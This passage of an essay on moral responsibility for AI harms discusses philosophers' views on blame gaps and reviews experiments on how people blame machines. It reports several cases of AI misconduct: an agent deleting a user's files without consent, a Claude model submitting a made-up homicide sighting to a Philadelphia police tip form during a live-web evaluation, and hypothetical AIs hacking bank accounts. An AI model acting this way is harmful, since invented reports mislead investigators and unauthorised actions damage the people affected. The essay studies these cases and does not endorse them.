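### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a shortage. He is concerned with answerability, and his condition for it is easy to meet. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she did nothing wrong.

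The blameless lorry driver who runs over a child meets this condition. The parents may ask him what happened and whether he took care, even if they already know the answers, and he would wrong them by saying that the death had nothing to do with him. After a crash involving a self-driving car, many people are in his position. Engineers have a duty to build in fail-safes, testers to try unusual conditions, interface designers to make warnings clear, users to stay alert, and executives to keep commercial goals from compromising safety.

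Kiener gives an example in which a car crashes because of two faults. Carol's software speeds the car up when it mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road, and Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither fault would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that both people are answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's duty to explain herself but does not remove it. In a variant, Dan's settings cause the crash, but Carol's faulty backup system would have caused it if they had not. Carol is then not answerable for the crash, because the fault in her system played no part in it.

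V's loss resembles the crash in the fog. He would still have his records if Z Inc. had required consent, if U had mentioned the other files and GenAIZ had acted on what he said, or if V had turned on the backups. Z Inc. therefore still has to answer V's questions despite the two emails about backups, and V is still partly responsible for the loss even if Z Inc. is also at fault.

Kiener sees a dilemma because nobody can pursue every contributor, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. But he also allows that it may be right to approach those with more responsibility first. This offers a solution, because it is not arbitrary to start with whoever knew most and could most easily have acted.

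He also suggests that a fair practice of answering to each other could remove the need for blame, although he accepts that blame may be warranted when an inquiry uncovers fault. The suggestion goes too far. If V learned that Z Inc. had dropped a consent request to make its demonstrations look faster, V would still have a complaint after the company explained itself. Kiener shows that there is nearly always somebody to ask, but there may still be nobody to blame if the answers reveal no fault.

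### Gaps that survive

That leaves some cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Suppose GenAIZ did have a consent request and Z Inc. had tested it on thousands of servers, but the agent skipped it because of a defect that no reasonable test would have found. Suppose also that V had backups but they failed. V would have nobody he could fairly resent, though everyone involved would still owe him an honest account of what happened.

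A second kind of gap is partial: people can be blamed, but the blame seems too mild for the harm. Suppose twenty people each make a small slip, and together the slips destroy a business. Each person deserves only mild blame, and adding the slips together doesn't justify blaming anyone more, because no single person made them all. Only the company could deserve more serious blame, if it was organised so that nobody caught the slips.

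The case is different when the culprits are anonymous or scattered across the internet. V might never find the person who released a dangerous agent, but that person could still be to blame.

In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher described a related problem, the retribution gap. He argued that people who suffer harm look for a culprit to punish, and that when a robot causes the harm, there will often be no such culprit. On his view, only people who intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent deserve retribution, so the retribution gap is wider than the gap in blame. If Z Inc.'s engineers were merely careless, V can fittingly blame them, but by Danaher's standard they deserve no retribution. He thinks gaps in compensation are much easier to close, since the law can make someone pay without finding them culpable.

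Danaher worries that people will find scapegoats. A manufacturer could deflect blame from itself by giving its robots features that attract blame, such as a human appearance. The public could also demand that programmers or managers suffer for things they could not have expected. He considers treating senior managers like military commanders, who take responsibility for their troops, and recalls Tomoyuki Yamashita. The Japanese general was executed for atrocities his soldiers committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

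Steven R. Kraaijeveld answered in 2020 with *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*. A debunking argument undermines a belief by showing that its origin has little to do with whether it is true. Kraaijeveld applies one to the intuition that somebody must be punished, and concludes that the intuition cannot justify punishment when a robot has done harm and there is no clear candidate for blame. He thinks people should try to control it, as they should an unwanted bias. The argument is hard to confine to robots, because the same intuition lies behind much punishment of human offenders. Danaher's warning also still stands, because people can want punishment that nobody deserves, and that wish can produce scapegoats even after philosophers have shown that it doesn't justify punishment.

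Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, propose filling the gap before anyone activates an autonomous robot, by having a person publicly accept responsibility for whatever it does. They call this writing a blank check. They think it is fairer than picking a scapegoat afterwards because the person volunteers before the outcome is known and can refuse, in which case the robot stays off. They also expect it to deter reckless deployment.

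The promise would give V someone who owed him an explanation and help, but it might not give him someone to resent. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that many philosophers think blame requires fault, and a promise to take the blame does not by itself show disregard for anyone. Resentment would fit if the volunteer had switched on a machine she should have known was dangerous, but it would then fit even if she had promised nothing. A company could also pay a junior employee to volunteer.

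### Whether a company can be the target

People often direct their anger at the company as a whole. V may know nothing about Z Inc.'s staff and still resent Z Inc. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2003 that such anger makes sense as anger at the organisation itself. People make demands of organisations and expect a response, and their resentment often can't be translated into resentment of particular members. For example, passengers may resent an airline for abandoning them even if no employee decided to do so.

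A company seems a poor target for resentment if the target must be able to grasp the complaint and feel guilty. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have states that function like guilt and indignation. It can come to treat its own conduct as wrong, commit itself to repairing the damage and change its procedures so that the wrong is not repeated. They argue that these capacities are what moral agency requires, whether or not the company feels anything.

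By this defence, GenAIZ could in principle qualify in the same way. At present, though, it relies on Z Inc. for any lasting change. Z Inc. can remember V's complaint next year, revise the product, pay him and give up revenue to prevent a repetition.

In *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (2019), David Shoemaker takes a position between these views. He argues that a corporation can be blameworthy because its conduct shows poor regard for others, yet not be blamable, because angry blame seeks a felt acknowledgement of the injury and a corporation has no feelings. The distinction is useful to V even if he rejects this account of anger. He can judge correctly that Z Inc. treated customers' data as unimportant, and can demand an admission, repair and a changed product. If he also wants someone to feel remorse, he has to look to the people who made the decisions.

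Resentment of a company therefore fits best when the fault lies in something the company itself does, such as a policy, a budget or a system of approval. If one engineer ignored a sound procedure, V's complaint is mainly against the engineer, though the company still owes V an answer. Penalizing only the company can also leave people dissatisfied. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, banks were fined, but much of the public was unsatisfied and people called for individual bankers to be punished.

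### Four questions for tracing blame

An investigator can put these points to use by asking four questions about everyone who contributed to a harm, including the victim.

1. Who chose? The relevant choices include releasing the system, giving it access and leaving out a safeguard, as well as giving the last instruction. A fault that played no part in the harm belongs in a separate list.
2. Who could foresee harm of this kind? Test results, earlier incidents and warnings are evidence. So are the precautions that people did take, because they reveal which dangers people had in mind.
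3. Who could have prevented it, and at what cost? Someone who could have done so cheaply has less excuse than someone who would have had to abandon the product.
4. Who learned of the harm, when, and whom did they tell? A person who was blameless for the event can still be to blame for keeping quiet about it.

Blaming someone for the original harm is fair only if the answers to the first three questions together support it. Someone who made a choice but could not have foreseen the harm has an excuse, unless she should have found out more, and someone who foresaw the harm but could do nothing about it is not to blame. Someone is answerable for the harm as long as she contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it.

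In V's case, Z Inc. chose to let the agent delete without consent, could foresee that data would be lost and could easily have prevented it. U chose to hand over the password and could have mentioned the other files, but he had less reason to expect trouble. V had two warnings and a free remedy. His carelessness mostly put his own property at risk, so other people have little reason to resent it, but it weakens his claim that Z Inc. was solely responsible for the loss. The facts of the case do not include when each party learned of the deletion, so the fourth question cannot be answered.

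### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from July 2026 raises questions about responsibility that the incomplete public record leaves open. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and included a tip form run by the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote on the form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the website contained no description of a perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

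Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody forwarded it to police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the episode among cases it describes as having "minimal real-world impact". That describes the outcome fairly, but the spam marking was not a precaution Anthropic had taken. If the tip had reached a detective, the company would have been just as careless, and an investigator might have spent days on a witness who did not exist.

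Claude chose the form and made up the sighting, and Anthropic chose to let it act on live pages. Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user at once, so this case lacks one common source of apparent gaps in responsibility, in which each company blames another.

Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The company added that further analysis might change its view of these cases. If the explanation is right, it is evidence against ill will, but it doesn't rule out indifference, since the page showed that the form concerned a killing. Claude may also have failed to connect its example text with real investigators, which would be a mistake rather than disregard for them. No published evidence shows which happened, but Anthropic's responsibility is much the same either way.

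The best evidence of foresight is the list of things Anthropic told the model not to do. According to Bot Mutiny, the list banned logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but it did not rule out submitting forms altogether. Whoever wrote it knew that the model's actions would have effects outside the test. Nobody could have predicted a false tip about this homicide, but a model that performs made-up tasks on random pages will sooner or later send made-up content to someone who takes it seriously. They might answer that a false police tip is destructive and so was already forbidden. That is a partial excuse, but it means that the only safeguard against sending one was a small model's interpretation of the vague word "destructive".

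Anthropic could easily have prevented the incident by using saved copies of webpages or blocking the model from submitting forms. It has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that, in its own tests, stopped every case in the report. Those tools may not have been available in July, but saved copies were. The police deserve little blame, since a tip line has to accept anonymous messages for witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

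The police most sharply criticised what happened afterwards, calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". That delay covers two periods, before and after Anthropic discovered the tip, which call for different judgements. The model submitted the tip on July 18. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. The police say they heard about it on October 7, while a note in Anthropic's report gives October 8.

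During the first period nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip, so any fault was in how the company monitored its models. It had the resources to monitor them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on September 9, 2026, describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts (records of what models did). Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage. The company was investigating four intrusions into outside systems and found no others as severe. If the Philadelphia transcript was in that collection, the search may have passed over it because a false tip is less serious than a break-in. If it was not, the search failed to cover a test that deliberately had a model working on live websites. Either possibility supports a charge of carelessness, and neither suggests that anyone hid the tip.

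The second delay, nine or ten days, was much shorter than the first, but by then people at Anthropic knew, and someone chose to wait. According to its note, the company told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. A review was reasonable before publishing a report about many incidents, but the police needed only one fact, that the tip dated July 18 was invented. Anthropic could have phoned them with that and promised details later. Until the police checked their records, a detective might have been relying on the tip.

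The police can therefore fairly blame Anthropic for running the test on live pages with such a weak safeguard, for taking ten weeks to notice, and, less seriously, for waiting to call. The company also deserves some credit for disclosing the incident, which the police had not known about. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Until someone outside the company can establish who wrote the instructions and who approved the use of live websites, the police have no basis for blaming any particular employee.

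## Measuring how much people blame machines, and why they do

Psychologists and philosophers have studied whether people in V's position would usually resent GenAIZ, which is a separate question from whether V should. They give participants short invented stories in which a machine does harm and ask how much blame it deserves. Their results conflict, partly because they ask the question in different ways.

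### What a blame rating records

Most of these studies use a separate scale for each party. A participant might give GenAIZ 60 points out of 100, U 50 and Z Inc. 80. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so she can blame everyone heavily or nobody at all. Researchers can then see whether one party's score changes when the story changes. However, one participant may give 60 points because she thinks the party did something seriously wrong, and another because she thinks it played a large part in the events.

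Another method is to ask participants to divide 100 points of blame among the parties. That suits research on juries, which may have to divide a single sum of damages. But every point given to GenAIZ has to be taken from somebody else, so blaming the machine can seem to reduce the blame on people even when nobody's opinion of them has changed. In a 2024 study by Joo, described in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who saw a more human-like mind in an AI system blamed the company behind it less when they had to divide the blame, but not when they rated each party separately.

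A yes-or-no question, such as "Does GenAIZ deserve any blame at all?", shows how many people reject the idea of blaming an AI system, which an average blame rating can hide. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) mentions an experiment in which an "advanced robot" received an average blame rating close to the middle of the scale. Most participants could have blamed it moderately, or half could have blamed it fully and half not at all. But a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish mild disapproval from fury.

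None of these methods shows what participants mean by "blame". Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) point out that people may say a forest fire is to blame for driving residents from their homes without thinking that anyone deserves punishment. Lima and colleagues deliberately left the word undefined because defining it would have tested how well participants could follow instructions. That is a fair reason, but they call the resulting scores "reactive attitudes" even though they asked how much blame each party deserved, not whether participants felt resentment or indignation.

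One partial remedy is to ask about causal and moral responsibility separately, as *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* did, so that participants notice the difference. Without such a prompt, people can seem to contradict themselves. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes participants who insisted that a driver's AI assistant was just a tool but still held it partly responsible. They may have meant only that the tool contributed to what happened.

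Researchers can also measure behavior. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants received points worth money and chose how much to punish people who had behaved selfishly after getting advice. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI system affected how responsible participants thought those people were, but not how much they punished them. Ratings of responsibility are therefore an unreliable guide to how people would treat the person or system they rate.

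### Anger at machines

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. The studies included more than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States, according to Gaskell's *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants reported less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. The proposed reason is that people see much less prejudice behind an algorithm's decision than behind a human's.

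Strawson's account would predict this result, since the harm stays the same and only the apparent ill will shrinks. Bigman and colleagues also found that companies get less credit when an algorithm reduces inequality than when employees do. That suggests people see less will, good or bad, in an algorithm, rather than simply being lenient toward machines.

Outrage over what happened to a stranger is closer to indignation than to resentment. Trust games come nearer to V's position because the people reporting anger have lost money themselves, though the sums are small compared with $100,000. One player hands over money, and the other can return a share or keep it all. Schniter and colleagues found in 2020 that people were less angry when an AI player betrayed them than when a human did.

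Even obvious anger can be hard to interpret. Lima and colleagues recall that people attacked autonomous vehicles after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The attackers may have resented the cars, but they may just as easily have feared them or been angry with companies whose staff they could not reach.

### Moral dilemmas

Much of the research on blame grew out of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues had either a human or a robot make the decision. Participants blamed the human more for sacrificing the one person than for doing nothing. They blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing and letting the larger group die.

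*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports further evidence of this asymmetry from three studies of a dilemma in which acting would kill one person but save four. Participants blamed humans more for acting and robots more for failing to act. When the robot looked more human, their judgments of it were closer to their judgments of a human.

People do not always think better of a robot for saving more lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, using a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent accident victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. Blame also varies with the dilemma. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, Yuyan Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed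 an AI agent more than a human in the trolley case, but equally when saving the group meant pushing someone off a footbridge. But Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that participants did not blame robots at all for their choices in the trolley case.

These experiments are of limited use to V. In a dilemma, people die whichever option the agent chooses, and the agent knows it, whereas GenAIZ could easily have asked a question and may have known nothing about V. Ordinary mistakes are a better comparison.

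### Two results about driving

Awad and colleagues ran five studies of crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Some of the cars had two drivers, each either a human or a machine. The primary driver steered, while the secondary driver watched and could override. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the primary driver failed to swerve and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. Participants scored both drivers on 100-point scales.

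When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver. In the first study, making the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's score, while whether the driver was human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by the following amounts.

| Study | Participants | Type of story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
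| 1 | 786 | Clear mistakes | 17 |
| 2 | 382 | Clear mistakes | 17 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between one death and five | 4 |
| 4 | 375 | Clear mistakes, told as news reports | 11 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Clear mistakes, told as news reports | 3 |

All five differences were statistically significant, but the smallest came from the sample that best represents the public. Awad and colleagues stress that 33 of 40 demographic groups in that sample leaned the same way, which shows that the direction is common, but a gap of three points would rarely change anyone's mind about a crash. The first three studies also combine scores for blame with scores for causing the death. In addition, "machine" refers to the car for some participants and to the company that designed it for others.

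A year later, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reported the opposite. Each participant read several stories in which a driver makes a mistake and crashes. The driver was always human for some participants and always a machine for others. The first of its two studies had 198 participants and compared simple with complex situations. The second had 317 and added unfamiliar situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. Participants in both studies blamed machines more than humans overall, although the second study's results for simple situations were inconclusive.

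The situation affected blame far more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 points for a mistake in a simple situation, 61 in an unfamiliar one and 47 in a complex one. Franklin and colleagues concede that the gap between humans and machines looks small, but say it could grow as people influence each other, because that would depend on how many people blame the machine more. Their averages don't show how many do. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people judge both drivers, or ask a yes-or-no question.

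They also doubt that people blame machines more because they expect machines to drive better, since their participants thought machines were more likely to make mistakes. They leave open the possibility that people hold machines to a higher standard. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame.

The two sets of results are compatible if the machine's score depends on whether a human shares the controls. The machine drives alone in Franklin and colleagues' stories, whereas in Awad and colleagues' stories with two mistakes, a human also fails and the machine's score falls. Awad and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. A fully automated car scored 76, while a machine sharing control with a human scored 60 as primary driver and 49 as secondary driver.

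Another difference is that Awad and colleagues' participants rated a human and a machine side by side, while Franklin and colleagues' participants rated only one kind of driver. Someone who rates only machines might compare each one with her idea of a typical machine. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank tested for this kind of effect in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by showing some participants the matching story about the other kind of agent. Seeing both stories made no significant difference, which leaves shared control as the better explanation. V's case resembles the shared car because he and U both contributed to the loss.

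### Whether people think a robot has a guilty mind

In criminal law, guilt usually requires a harmful act and a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that harm will follow. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked whether people would attribute such a state of mind to a robot. Each of their 513 American participants read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The season was either dry, and many people fell ill as a result, or rainy, and nobody did.

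Whether Jarvis knew affected blame the most. Once the other factors were set aside, it accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation, and the kind of agent he was accounted for about 4%. Participants judged the act about equally wrong for all three agents. They blamed the company about as much as the human, and blamed the robot somewhat less in most versions.

Participants were just as ready to say that the robot knew. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might say "knew" of a robot only as a figure of speech, so they also offered the word in quotation marks and the weaker phrase "had information". Participants didn't prefer these for the robot. They saw the robot as more reckless than malicious. Very few seem to have thought that it *wanted* to pollute the water, since average agreement stayed below the middle of the scale even when it knew.

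Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if the rain saved them. The statistical evidence for this is weak, with only about forty people per version. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people start looking for a human who is really responsible once there are victims, but can blame the robot freely when there are none. If so, people are least inclined to blame the machine in situations like V's.

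In a companion experiment, reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) gave 347 participants a similar fertilizer story and varied how sophisticated the AI system was. People blamed the system to the extent that they thought it had known of a substantial risk, and whether they thought so depended on the abilities they saw in it. Participants in the earlier study had accepted that the robot knew of the risk because it was part of the story, but here people's view of the system's mind changed with the description of its abilities.

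Both experiments depend on wording. The first described its robot as "equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions", which partly tells participants what sort of thing it is. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) shows how much such language can matter. Its seven experiments compared people's judgements of good and bad consequences. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed those terms and clarified the question about responsibility, participants gave robots and humans more praise and saw more intention behind good consequences. The researchers made both changes together, so the effect of each is unclear. The word "assumed" in the account of V's loss could sway readers in the same way.

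### Newer comparisons

Awad and colleagues collected their first data in 2017, when few people had given an AI system a task in ordinary language. In 2024, *The AI Double Standard* still described the evidence as unclear on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Newer experiments have mostly narrowed down the conditions under which people blame machines more and those under which they blame them less.

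*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no general difference between how much people blame humans and machines. In the first two studies, participants blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who kept to it, regardless of which agent was the machine. In the third, more blame for one agent went with less for the other, again regardless of which was the machine. This supports the idea that how much people blame a machine depends on who else is in the scenario.

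*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story much closer to V's. A user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI an average of 78 points of blame out of 100 and the user 45. Because the AI had done the hacking, its higher score does not show that participants were stricter with machines than with people.

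So Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. In one version, an AI told a human to make money, and the human decided to hack the accounts. In another, the AI also specified the hacking, and the human carried it out. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI. They also tended to assign more causality and blame to a human than to an AI that had made the same decision or performed the same action. People can therefore blame an AI agent heavily while still holding AI to a milder standard, because the agent is often the party that did the damage. A test of whether people are unfair to GenAIZ should compare it with a technician who did the same thing, not with U.

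Other recent findings vary by setting. Carro and Lagnado cite studies from 2025 in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, held AI more responsible in everyday collaboration, and judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) gives evidence that people hold a human more responsible when the teammate is an AI than when it is another human. Whether people blame machines more than humans therefore seems to depend on who made the mistake, whether anyone else could have prevented it, and what participants think the machine can do.

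### What predicts blame for a machine

Malle and colleagues' path model is a general theory of how people arrive at blame. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, people consider whether an agent caused the outcome and whether it did so intentionally. If the outcome was unintended, blame depends on whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and was able to. On this model, someone who blames GenAIZ without thinking it meant harm would believe that it ought to have checked whose files they were and could have done so.

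In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas in two experiments with 911 participants in total. Participants used an AI-based app to sort pictures of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, then read a story in which someone was poisoned because of the app's mistaken advice. In the second experiment, how much participants blamed each party depended on whether they thought it was obliged and able to prevent the poisoning, as the path model predicts. How much of a mind they saw in the AI was indirectly linked to blame. Participants also blamed themselves more if they thought they could have recognised the wrong classification.

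In the first experiment, people blamed the app less when it explained its classifications, but Lima and colleagues found no such effect. The results may differ because of what the explanations let people do. Someone looking at a picture of a mushroom can use an explanation to check the app, which makes catching the error partly her job. In Lima and colleagues' stories, the participant was an onlooker, and the explanation was a sentence about somebody else's rejected application.

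Lima and colleagues' three studies also tested unfairness and harm. In the first, with 209 participants, an AI system rejects Taylor's job application. Depending on the version, the system gives no reason, says that she lacks experience, or says that it rejected her because she is a woman. In the second, with 406 participants, a hospital system classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient although she has symptoms of a heart attack. She either receives medication or dies after waiting eight hours. The third, with 538 participants, added kidney failure and explanations based on race, which a hospital might really use. Participants rated blame from 0 to 6.

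A sexist or racist explanation raised blame for the people and companies involved but had almost no effect on blame for the machine. Taylor's death raised blame for the machine only slightly. How participants justified their ratings of the AI predicted its blame much better. Lima and colleagues sorted these justifications into four kinds, and an answer could belong to more than one.

- Machine: the AI made the judgement, or is to blame.
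- Not machine: nobody can blame software.
- Programming: people built it, and it only did what they programmed it to do.
- Usage: the user is to blame, or someone should have been supervising.

Other things being equal, a "machine" answer was associated with a blame score 1.8 points higher, and a "not machine" answer with a score 1.4 points lower. People who mentioned programming gave the AI a blame score about a point lower. A statistical model with these categories accounted for 44% of the variation in blame for the AI. Without them, the model still included the explanation and the harm but accounted for only 3%.

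Those figures overstate how much has been explained. Participants were justifying a score they had just given, so anyone who had chosen a high one was likely to write that the AI was to blame, which is almost the same answer again. A stronger test would ask people, before they read about a harm, whether machines can be blameworthy, or would change their minds about this and see whether their ratings change too. In the third study the researchers tried something similar by telling some participants that the system had learned its own rules, but this hardly affected how autonomous they thought it was.

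Unfairness affected blame for people and blame for the machine differently, and this finding is more reliable because it does not depend on those answers.

How human-like a machine seems predicts blame less reliably. According to Scimex, people blamed an AI more when they saw a more human-like mind in it, which the researcher sometimes encouraged by giving the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. But anthropomorphism was only weakly linked to the fault that Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors assigned to GenAIZ. A name and a hobby also don't show whether a system can recognise a risk, the kind of ability that mattered in the second fertilizer experiment.

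### From ratings to fittingness

Stuart and Kneer accept that their participants could be mistaken about robots. They add that blame is a social phenomenon, and that the "court of public opinion" often decides who is blameworthy. Public opinion does often decide the consequences, since companies and legislators respond to public blame whether or not it is justified. But it would take a strong Strawsonian view for public opinion to determine whether blame is fitting. Even then, ratings would be the wrong evidence, because participants who spend a few minutes scoring an invented robot have no real dealings with it.

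The experiments are more useful for showing what people think blame requires. Participants cared about what the machine knew, whether it had an obligation and whether it could have prevented the harm, which are close to the conditions philosophers set for blaming human beings. Someone who blames GenAIZ and a philosopher who exempts it may therefore apply the same standard and disagree only about whether the system meets it. If so, evidence about GenAIZ, such as the results of repeated trials, could change the first person's mind.

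Some findings give a reason to distrust people's intuitions about blame. Rain that falls after the robot has spread the fertilizer can't affect what the robot knew beforehand, so people whose judgement of its guilt varies with the weather are responding to something other than what it knew. The same problem arises when people blame humans and companies. When the human or the company did not know about the pollution, participants blamed them more if people fell ill, although that too was a matter of luck.

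Taylor's case bears most directly on resentment. If people resented the hiring system for its attitude toward her, they should have blamed it more when it rejected her for being a woman than when it rejected her for lack of experience. But average blame barely differed. People who think software is exempt from blame lower the average and have no reason to blame it more for sexism, but many participants did blame the machine. Perhaps they saw no contempt in a sexist output, or meant only that the system had produced a bad decision. Either way, they could give it a high blame score without thinking that it had disregarded anyone.

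## Testing whether blame on the machine reduces blame on people

Blame displacement means that people blame a person or company less because they blame the AI system. To show it, researchers have to compare how much people blame the person or company in two situations, one where they also blame the AI system and one where they don't. A high blame score for the AI system in the first situation is not enough. Suppose a survey finds that people give GenAIZ 80 points of blame out of 100 and Z Inc. 50. They might have given Z Inc. the same 50 points even if nobody had thought of blaming GenAIZ.

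A good test would keep the people's conduct the same in every version of a story and change only how much participants blame the machine. Researchers could persuade half the participants that blaming software makes no sense, then check whether that half blames Z Inc. more. Participants would also have to score each party separately instead of dividing a fixed total. Few experiments do all of this. The mock-jury study of V's case comes close, since it took the AI system off the list of parties at fault and found that its share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Most of the others also change what the people did.

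People are sometimes right to blame a person less. If they blamed U heavily because they thought he had chosen the files himself, they ought to blame him less once they learn that GenAIZ chose them. The worry is that people will blame something that doesn't deserve it instead of someone who does. On present evidence GenAIZ is exempt from blame, so if Z Inc. escapes blame because people are angry with GenAIZ, nobody answers for Z Inc.'s part in the wrong.

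### Who chose to hack the bank

The bank-hacking story comes from the first of five studies that Carro and Lagnado ran with British and American participants. No participants read a version without the AI, so the AI's higher score can't show that people blamed the user, Henry Brown, any less because the AI was involved.

The second study varied how much the AI decided. When Brown told it to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank, participants gave him 87 points and the AI 47. When he only asked it to "generate money quickly" and it chose hacking, they gave him 50 and the AI 74. Brown's lower score in the second version doesn't show that blame moved from him to the AI, because he made a vague request instead of ordering a crime and so deserves less blame whatever anyone thinks of the AI.

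In a third version, Brown made no request. He told the AI about his political projects and his hopes of raising money for a campaign, and the AI decided on its own to seek money and hack the accounts. Participants still gave him 49 points, almost the same as when he had made the request. Perhaps they thought he should have been more careful about what he told the AI, or perhaps they wanted a human to blame.

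The third study swapped the roles, so the AI instructed Brown. The table compares the blame that humans and AI systems received in the same role.

| Part in the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked them on instruction | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack them and did so | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the human more in every part, by between 20 and 40 points. The gap was largest for following an order to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI as bound by its instructions. The higher blame for humans makes it unlikely that people generally use machines to excuse them. But comparing humans with machines doesn't show whether displacement occurs, that is, whether people would have blamed the same human more if they had blamed the machine less.

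### Adding a developer, then dividing the machine

The fourth study is closer to V's case because it includes a company. In one version, the AI again chooses to hack after Brown's vague request, but its developer has skipped security tests that could have predicted the failure, and Brown leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping. The fifth study drops the developer and describes the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that carries out the plan. Both studies can be compared with the earlier versions in which the AI chose to hack.

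| Version | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45 | 78 | not mentioned |
| Study 2, money for a political campaign | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| Study 4, developer skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Study 5, AI described as two parts | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | not mentioned |

Carro and Lagnado compare the fourth study with the second and conclude that the developer's presence lowers ratings of the user but leaves those of the AI largely unaffected. The data support this only weakly. Brown's drop from 50 to 36 just reaches statistical significance and the AI's five-point drop does not, but a direct test found no reliable difference between the two drops. Brown also has a political campaign in the second study but not in the fourth. The first study has no campaign either, so it is a fairer baseline, and Brown's rating in the fourth study is only nine points lower than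 in the first. With samples of this size and such widely spread scores, that difference could easily be chance.

If the drop is real, it may be because participants thought the losses were more likely to have happened without Brown when the developer was negligent. In the second study, their estimate of that likelihood rose from 41 to 57 out of 100. This makes sense, because if an innocent request can set off a dangerous product, someone else's request would probably have done so. When Brown ordered the hacking himself, the estimate rose more, from about 24 to 59, but his blame stayed at about 88. People may therefore blame a user less when they think he was replaceable, but only if he meant no harm.

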